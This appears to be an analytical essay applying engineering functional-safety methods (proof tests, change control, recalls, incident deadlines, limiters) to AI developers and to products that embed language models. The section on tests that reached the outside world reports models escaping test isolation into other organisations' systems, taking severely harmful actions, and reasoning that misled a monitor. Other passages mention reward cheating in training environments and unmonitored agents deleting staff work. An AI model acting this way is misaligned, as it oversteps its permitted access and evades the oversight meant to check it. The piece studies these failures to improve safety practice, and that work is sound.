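If a manager tests the valve every two years instead of every six months, perhaps to avoid shutting down the plant, the valve is four times as likely to fail when needed. The valve is needed about once in 50 years, so even with a perfect sensor and controller, the reactor would burst about once in 2,500 years instead of once in 10,000.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. But closing a valve in an empty pipe doesn't show that it can close against full pressure. Suppose the six-monthly test finds 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the valve after 20 years. The average probability of failure is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5/2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 20/2, or about 0.025. That is about five times the figure in the table, and about 80% of it comes from faults the test can't find. A test that finds more faults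 would therefore lower the probability much more than running the same test more often.

Operators also have to check the other assumptions. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires them to compare the failures and emergencies they record with the figures used in the design. If the cooling fails three times in the first five years instead of the expected once, this could be bad luck, since three or more failures would occur about 8% of the time if the original estimate were right. But if the true rate is 0.6 failures a year, the reactor in the safety case will burst 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.00024 times a year, more than twice the limit. The operator would be wise to look for the cause without waiting for more failures.

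### Analysing a change before making it

In 1974, engineers at the Flixborough chemical works in England removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody properly calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it. The pipe failed about two months later, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before any change to a safety system. Engineers work out which hazards and safety functions could be affected, then go back to the earliest stage of the work that the change puts in doubt. ISO 26262 has a similar procedure for cars.

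Suppose the reactor's owner wants to use a faster catalyst. The equipment stays the same, but after a cooling failure the pressure becomes dangerous in 30 seconds instead of ten minutes. The operator no longer has time to respond to the alarm, and without the alarm, as calculated earlier, the shut-off function needs SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. A review of only the new catalyst's chemistry could easily miss this.

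### Surveillance, vigilance and recall

ISO 14971 requires a medical device maker to keep collecting information after a device goes on sale, from its own production, users, service staff, scientific papers and similar products. The maker has to check whether this information reveals a new hazard, shows that a known risk is no longer acceptable or changes the balance of benefit and risk. It also has to consider whether the state of the art has advanced, because a risk that used to be acceptable may not be acceptable once a safer design exists.

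European Union law also requires a periodic safety report, at least yearly for higher-risk devices, and "vigilance" reports on serious incidents. An incident counts as serious even if it only might have led to death or serious harm. If a nurse notices a pump running ten times too fast and stops it in time, the maker may still have to report it. American rules similarly require reports of malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.

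Car makers in the United States must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and must normally repair it for free. The weak point is that the five days don't begin until the company accepts that a defect exists.

General Motors took about a decade to recognize that a faulty ignition switch was a safety problem. In 2002, one of its engineers approved the switch even though it turned more easily than the specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. GM staff treated this as a matter of customer convenience because drivers could still steer and brake, although with more effort. They overlooked that the switch also disabled the airbags when it slipped out of position. In the terms of ISO 26262, which did not yet exist, they had considered controllability but underestimated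 severity.

Poor change control then made the problem harder to find. In 2006 the engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators couldn't see why later cars behaved differently. A Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch with the airbags in 2007, after a crash that killed two teenagers. GM had the report in its files but did not begin the recall until February 2014, and it eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars. The company had at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, but its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

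Even 124 deaths would be hard to see in general accident statistics. If the cars had been on the road for an average of eight years, those deaths amount to about one per 170,000 car-years. American roads overall had roughly one death per 7,000 vehicle-years, so the switch raised the death rate by only about 4%. To find the defect, someone had to examine individual crashes and ask why the airbags hadn't opened.

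### Risk reports and changes to running models

Anthropic's risk reports resemble the periodic reports on medical devices, but are more frequent. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes one every three to six months, covering its models and safeguards as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It must also describe noteworthy changes to the safeguards since the last report and explain whether its decisions to use powerful models internally still look reasonable. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the risk was acceptable.

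Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers has a large advantage over car makers because it can add a filter for every user at once, whereas GM had to persuade owners to visit a garage. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using models without permission, including its powerful Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. But the contractors had had access for several weeks before the tip.

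Developers can also introduce mistakes quickly. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating new training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze changes to the environments for roughly a month and required repaired ones to pass a new review. It found problems in over 10% of them, including broken tasks and ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. This process resembles engineering change control. Some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, a weakness also familiar from engineering.

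### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The table compares their deadlines with those for devices and cars.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| | Death or an unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
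| US vehicle law | A safety defect | 5 working days |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
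| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines look much like those for medical devices. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the definitions for medical devices. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses could therefore go unreported, which seems a mistake because they are most of the evidence anyone will have about rare disasters.

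None of these deadlines limits how long a developer can take to detect an incident. A developer that discovers an incident seven months after it happens and reports it the next day has met every deadline in the table.

### Eleven months without a filter

The lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected the platforms where contractors test its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to them. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not reliably have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

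The same fault disabled the record of suspicious conversations, so anyone looking for them had to go back to the original transcripts. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, rated the risk "very low" while the gap was still open, and did not cover these platforms.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the models' safety. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the 378, and found no clear misuse. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none in a sample of 30 means that up to about 10% of the safety-testing conversations, or around 35, could still involve misuse. The search would also have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

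The lapse probably did little harm, as Anthropic argues, but it showed that the company could lose an important safeguard for almost a year without noticing. Anthropic acknowledged that similar problems were now more likely, and retrospectively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". This was the right response, just as an engineer who finds a valve that nobody has tested since its installation should check the other valves too.

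Mowshowitz points out that, according to the same report, a filter meant to keep certain misleading material out of training data had also not worked properly for several generations of models. In another case, an employee's AI agents ran unmonitored on computers with access to sensitive resources, and staff discovered this only because the agents accidentally deleted other people's work.

AI developers could easily adopt proof testing. Every day, a developer could use every route to the model to send harmless test requests that the filter should block. A fault like Anthropic's would then last about a day instead of eleven months. Such a test would show that the filter is on, but not that it would stop a clever attacker, just as closing a valve in an empty pipe doesn't show that it can withstand full pressure.

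### Tests that reached the outside world

Developers test dangerous abilities with some safeguards switched off, on the assumption that the model can't reach real systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records.

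Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic and an outside partner had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment had internet access. Anthropic found the incidents within two days of starting its search, began notifying the organisations three days after that, and published its account on 30 July. It had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

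Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Amodei that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also noted that an OpenAI team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had escalated it. OpenAI, like GM, already had a warning inside the company. Casar has a point about detection, but Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, which also shows the value of publishing incidents.

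Anthropic revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Researchers had rerun parts of the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own written reasoning.

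In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Nobody knows how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, but Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious. One of its new monitoring methods would also have missed the case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. The method caught the other cases the company tried, and a separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

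Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, before this analysis was complete. According to The Next Web, senior staff had disputed that decision. Anthropic has since found stronger evidence of misalignment, so it will have to consider in its next risk report whether "low" is still right.

Anthropic paused the cybersecurity tests while it improved isolation and added a monitor that can stop a dangerous action before it happens. It now requires outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before each test, they should check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and tell the model explicitly what it may and may not touch. An unsolvable task is a hazard because a model that can't reach its target may look for another way to reach it.

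OpenAI's training pause and new monitoring rules, described earlier, extended further into development. The company also introduced continuous security testing, according to Maundrill's (2026) *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original Preparedness Framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

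Sealing the test environment doesn't solve the whole problem. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Too little time to learn from use

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow a supplier to argue from past performance that a part is "proven in use", but only if the new part and its conditions of use are sufficiently similar to the old ones. For example, the steering controller in this year's car may be nearly identical to an earlier version whose units have together run for hundreds of millions of hours.

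A frontier model rarely stays in place that long. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had moved on to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by November. If a model is in use for four months without a catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of nine catastrophes a year, which is far too high to be evidence of safety. Outside reviews also lag behind new releases. METR's review of automated research, published in November, covered models as of 15 July.

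Experience with earlier models still provides some evidence about a new one, since developers reuse many of their methods. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common from one production model to the next. But Mythos 5 did unusually badly on the related tests, so past improvement doesn't guarantee that the next model will be better. In a product with so many users, common problems will show up within weeks, and the developer can fix them in the next version. Rare and severe harms are harder to assess, because even years of use would provide little evidence about them.

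New tools and better prompts can also change what an existing model can do. In a factory, someone has to request a change before engineers analyse its impact. With a general-purpose model, the change may happen on a customer's computer without the developer knowing. Anthropic's triggers for an analysis between risk reports cover new models and models in internal use, so if a new tool makes an old public model more dangerous, the analysis might have to wait for the next regular report.

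A developer could adapt change control by recording which tools, permissions and user groups a risk assessment covers, and repeating the assessment when any of them changes substantially. It could enforce this fairly well for its own products, but would have much less control over software that customers build around the model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. This lets researchers examine the model, and lets companies adapt it and keep their data private. But the developer can no longer add a filter to those copies, monitor their use or ban a user. People can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200.

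Car recalls are never complete, because some owners ignore the letters, but if GM repairs 90% of the cars, it removes roughly 90% of the danger. Even if a developer persuaded 99% of users to delete a dangerous open-weight model, the danger might hardly fall, because an attacker needs only one copy and can make more. The same is true of a closed model once someone has stolen its weights.

A developer that publishes weights therefore can't make its acceptance conditional on what it later learns. It has to consider what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards and adding tools that don't exist yet. The 3/*n* rule and the proof test don't help with that, because both depend on someone being able to act on the result.

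The developer can reduce the uncertainty by offering the model only through its own service at first and publishing the weights after some months of use. During those months, it could still withdraw the model if users found a dangerous ability. The delay would not reveal what people could do after retraining the model, so the developer would have to test that itself before publication. If those tests left serious doubt about whether the model could be put to catastrophic use, HSE's rule that precautions should be stricter where harm is irreversible would favour keeping the weights private.

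## Using a general-purpose model inside a car, medical device or machine

A manufacturer that builds a language model into a regulated product has to justify the risk under the engineering standards, whatever the model's developer decided under its own framework. A car maker might want drivers to talk to the car, or an infusion pump maker might want nurses to set the pump by voice. Many such products would use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and answers requests over the internet. The manufacturer is then responsible for a part it did not make and can't inspect.

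### How engineers accept parts made by others

Cars and medical devices have long contained chips and operating systems whose makers knew nothing about the final product, and the standards provide several ways to use such components.

Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part without a particular vehicle in mind, as a "safety element out of context". A chip maker can develop a microcontroller to ASIL D before anyone orders it for a steering system. It has to guess which safety requirements the chip will have to meet, and it lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual. It might assume that a separate circuit checks the chip every 10 milliseconds, and that the car is safe if the chip switches itself off. The steering supplier compares each assumption with the real design. In a driverless car, which has to keep steering after a fault, the second assumption would be false, so the supplier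 would need a backup chip or a different design.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, is more permissive. It allows "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP), which includes generally available software not developed for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer may use SOUP even where a failure could kill a patient, but it must record the exact version. In the two higher safety classes, it must also specify what the software has to do and how well, and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could be dangerous.

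IEC 61508 accepts evidence from prior use, the "proven in use" argument described earlier. The operating records must show that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough in one specific configuration of the part. By Ladkin's figures, a SIL 2 function in continuous use needs about 3 million hours without a failure. A sensor installed in thousands of factories could reach that within months.

### Trying these routes with a language model

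A language model does not qualify as a safety element out of context because its developer has not built it to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) or written a safety manual. The car maker could write its own assumptions about the model, but the developer would have no duty to keep them true. Developers' standard terms of service usually disclaim responsibility for whether a model suits a particular purpose.

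The model also has no specification to test against. ISO and IEC discuss this problem in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In machine learning, the training data take the place of a specification, so engineers have no individual requirements to check the model's behaviour against. They also can't test one precaution at a time, because training data added to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles another.

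The SOUP route looks more promising, since it doesn't require development records. A manufacturer can specify the one task it needs, such as converting a spoken blood glucose reading into the right number, and ignore everything else the model can do. But model developers don't publish fault lists like those for an operating system, and the model may change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the underlying model can determine what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If an update made the model more cautious about drug questions, a nurse might stop getting answers. Developers often offer dated versions that don't change, but they eventually retire them, and a car may stay on the road for 15 years.

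A manufacturer that downloaded an open-weight model could keep the same version for as long as it liked, because nobody can recall published weights. That permanence is useful here, although it is a serious drawback when a model is dangerous. The manufacturer would still have no specification and little evidence of how the developer trained the model.

If a million people are using a hosted model at any moment, it accumulates 3 million hours of prior use in three hours, but those hours are weak evidence that it would be safe in a medical device. Nobody checks most of the answers, so the number of failures is unknown, and hardly any of the conversations resemble the use of an infusion pump. The count would also start again with each new version.

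### New standards for AI in cars and machines

Car makers have two documents that deal with AI more directly. The first, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The car maker improves how the system handles the known hazardous ones and searches for unknown ones, until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach requires a defined driving task.

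ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, covers errors and inadequate outputs from AI inside the vehicle. It also covers interactions with outside AI that affect the vehicle's safety, but places no requirements on how the developer of that AI builds it. A car maker that uses a hosted model therefore has to deal with the consequences of the model's mistakes. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, and ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals, dated the same day, for a two-part replacement.

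For functional safety in general, TR 5469 classifies AI by how a product uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system | Decides when to stop a machine |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system | Writes part of its program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Changes how often the function has to act |
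| D | Is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function | Runs in a sealed-off part of the computer |

It also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing standards, and class II with existing standards plus additional methods. No known methods were sufficient for class III when the report came out. A large language model almost certainly belongs in class III, so engineers had no accepted way to use one at levels A to C. At level D, they can apply existing standards to any class.

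TR 5469 contains information but no requirements. ISO and IEC are writing requirements in a successor, TS 22440. The requirements will also cover conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

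### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. The manufacturer must then manage the risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. According to National Law Review, an amendment postponing these duties took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in products.

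The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission can instead add AI requirements under machinery law, and can limit how the Act applies where medical device law already has similar requirements. Most of the Act already did not apply to cars.

The Act would help with the missing evidence by requiring a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the manufacturer on what information and technical access it will provide. Nobody knows yet how much a frontier developer would agree to share, and a small device maker has little bargaining power.

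The US FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments by 19 October 2026 and stated that it was not guidance. It received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA proposes to grade each function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

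*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares these scales with probability and severity in ISO 14971. The first scale seems closer to controllability in ISO 26262, because it concerns whether a person could catch a mistake rather than how often the model makes one. The proposal also lacks the last step of the ASIL method, since the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each combination of grades would require, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

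The FDA is considering tests modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed, partly because, as MedTech Dive reports, a generative model may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. A device would first have to pass benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by running the device on real cases without letting it affect treatment. Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write the design requirements that a maker would use to set its pass marks.

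The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the model inside it. To help device makers that can't inspect a model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file, which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that such a file would not authorise the model for any use. The file could supply some of the development evidence that a safety manual normally provides, but it wouldn't by itself stop the developer from changing the model.

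The FDA already has a suitable tool for handling changes, the predetermined change control plan. The device maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and once the FDA approves the plan, those changes need no new application. This works well when the maker controls the changes, but the developer of a hosted model changes it on its own schedule. The FDA has therefore asked how device makers could detect changes in other companies' models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One option would be a daily test like the one suggested earlier for filters, in which the maker asks the model a fixed set of questions and checks whether its answers have changed.

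### A robot arm with a limiter

Engineers can often avoid the problem by giving the safety function to a separate, simple component that limits what the model can do. They develop and verify this component to the required integrity level, assuming that the model may do anything.

A factory robot might follow spoken requests such as "bring me the next gearbox cover", using a hosted language model to turn each request into a series of movements. A wrong movement could drive the arm into a worker's head. If the hazard analysis called for SIL 2, nobody could show that the model met it, so the manufacturer would add a safety controller with its own laser scanner to measure the distance from the arm to the nearest person. The controller would limit the arm to 1 metre per second and stop it if anyone came too close.

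The stopping distance has to allow for movement by both the person and the arm:

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks towards the arm while the controller reacts (0.1 s) and the arm brakes (0.4 s) | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.8 m |
| The arm keeps moving while the controller reacts | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.1 m |
| The arm slows to a stop | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.2 m |
| Measurement error and an outstretched hand (simplified) | | 0.2 m |
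| Total | | 1.3 m |

The controller therefore cuts the motor's power and applies the brakes whenever someone is within 1.3 metres. This rule is simple enough for engineers to specify completely, program in a few pages of code and test thoroughly.

Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 3 times in 10 million hours, the controller once and the brakes twice. The total is 6, within the SIL 2 limit of 10 failures in 10 million hours. If the robot runs day and night, random hardware failures will disable the limiter about once in 190 years. These failures can't cause collisions more often than that, even if the model sends the arm towards someone every minute.

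In the reactor example, the analysts credited the operator's alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of ten. Here they assume the model does not reduce the risk, so most of the missing evidence is unnecessary for this hazard. The manufacturer can switch to a new model without recalculating the collision risk, as long as the limiter still works and the assumptions behind it still hold.

It also helps with the classification in TR 5469. If the engineers assumed that the model would rarely send the arm towards people, the model would be at level C, because its behaviour would affect how often the limiter had to act. If they assume the worst command at every moment and keep the two systems separate, they have a good argument for level D. The separation has to include the limiter's settings. A model that could reach them over the factory network might change 1.3 metres to 0.3, so changing them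 should require a physical key.

But the limiter makes the robot less useful. The robot can't hand the worker a gearbox cover, because it has to stop 1.3 metres away. At a quarter of the speed, with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.56 metres, which is still too far. The manufacturer could have the arm put the cover on a table and move away before the worker picks it up. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI system so much that it behaves like the limiter, and then there is little point in using AI.

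This limiter also covers only one hazard. If the arm leaves a heavy cover on the edge of a shelf and the cover falls on someone an hour later, the controller won't have detected a problem. A rule that the arm may put things down only in marked places on the table would prevent this, but the engineers have to think of the hazard first, and a general-purpose model can produce movements that nobody anticipated.

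### UpDoc, a cleared insulin app

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route, by comparison with an earlier dose calculator called d-Nav (FDA, 2025). Patients report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the adjustment rules, which the app uses to calculate each new dose. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't include, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and how well people could use it, but ran no clinical trial.

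The FDA's documents on this clearance never mention a language model. In June 2026 the company announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* treats the announcement as referring to the December clearance and explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, says the announcement could instead refer to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published. It also notes that the public record doesn't identify the model or its version. Reports from 2024 named GPT-4 and several Google models.

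If Steptoe is right, UpDoc has much the same design as the robot, with a conversational model outside and a simple, testable program inside. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also describes an approved change plan that requires every change to keep the dose calculation deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Under the plan, the company can add languages and new ways to enter data without another application. The plan doesn't list replacing a language model, so if a developer retired the app's model, UpDoc would have to work out whether the replacement needed a new clearance.

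Unlike the robot's limiter, which has its own scanner, UpDoc's dose calculator can depend on information from the conversation. If that information is wrong, the calculator can produce the wrong dose even when it applies the correct rule. Innolitics considers this the main risk from the language model.

For example, a patient on 20 units of insulin reports a dangerously low glucose reading of 65 mg/dl, but the model records 165. If the target range is 80 to 130, the calculator could raise the dose by its 20% limit, to 24 units, when it should reduce it. If the same mistake happened at four adjustments in a row, the dose would reach 20 × 1.2⁴, or about 41 units, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. The 20% limit gives people time to notice the error but doesn't correct it.

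Patients can avoid this by connecting a glucose meter that sends its readings directly to the app. Symptoms are harder because no meter measures them. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit shaky" and the model doesn't record it as a symptom, the lock won't engage. The app could ask the patient to confirm a list of symptoms on the screen before each dose change, which would take a little longer but wouldn't depend on the model.

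### Advice, driving and other tasks without a simple check

A limiter can restrict an action such as moving an arm or raising a dose, but it can't easily restrict advice. For example, if a red brake warning light comes on and the driver asks the car's assistant whether it is safe to continue, the assistant might wrongly answer yes, and the brakes might then fail. A simple program couldn't be relied on to catch that error, because it can't determine whether an arbitrary sentence about brakes is true.

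Tesla began putting the chatbot Grok in its cars in July 2025, and at first Grok couldn't issue commands to the car. That is a sensible precaution against unwanted braking or steering, but it doesn't prevent bad advice. When a driver asks about a warning light, a car maker could limit the model to quoting approved passages from the owner's manual. But the model could still choose the wrong passage, and the driver might describe the wrong light.

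Manufacturers often rely on a person to check the model's advice. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 case in 100 and a doctor catches nine out of ten, 1 patient in 1,000 receives dangerous treatment. If the doctor comes to trust the model and catches only half, 5 in 1,000 do. A better model could make this worse, since people check less carefully when mistakes are rare. TR 5469 also warns that human supervision can introduce new risks. It gives the example of a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, can't understand why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

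Cognita Chest X-Ray, a model that drafts radiology reports, has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation. This gives the company closer contact with the FDA during development but doesn't allow it to sell the product. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports that preliminary data showed an 18% improvement in the efficiency of reading X-rays. A radiologist could check the drafts by reading every image as carefully as before, but this would probably use up much of the time saved.

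American law excludes some software that advises health professionals from device regulation, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, which could lead to wider use of language models in radiology, according to Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The exclusion makes sense if doctors actually review the reasoning. But it also gives companies a reason to build software that advises rather than acts, which is the kind of software a limiter helps least.

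A limiter for driving in traffic would have to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, because one that braked for every radar echo would stop the car for bridges and road signs. That recognition is itself a task for machine learning. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard. TR 5469 accepts that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions.

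For some tasks, a manufacturer can use the model during development and leave it out of the product. A language model could write the program for a dose calculator, and engineers could review it, test it or prove mathematically that it follows the dosing rules. TR 5469 puts this use at level B and lists no accepted methods for class III technology at that level, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for AI-based software tools. That seems too cautious if the engineers verify the finished program as thoroughly as they would one written by a person. They can do this for a dose calculator because a clinician can specify the correct dose for each set of inputs, but nobody can write a similar specification for an open-ended conversation with a patient.
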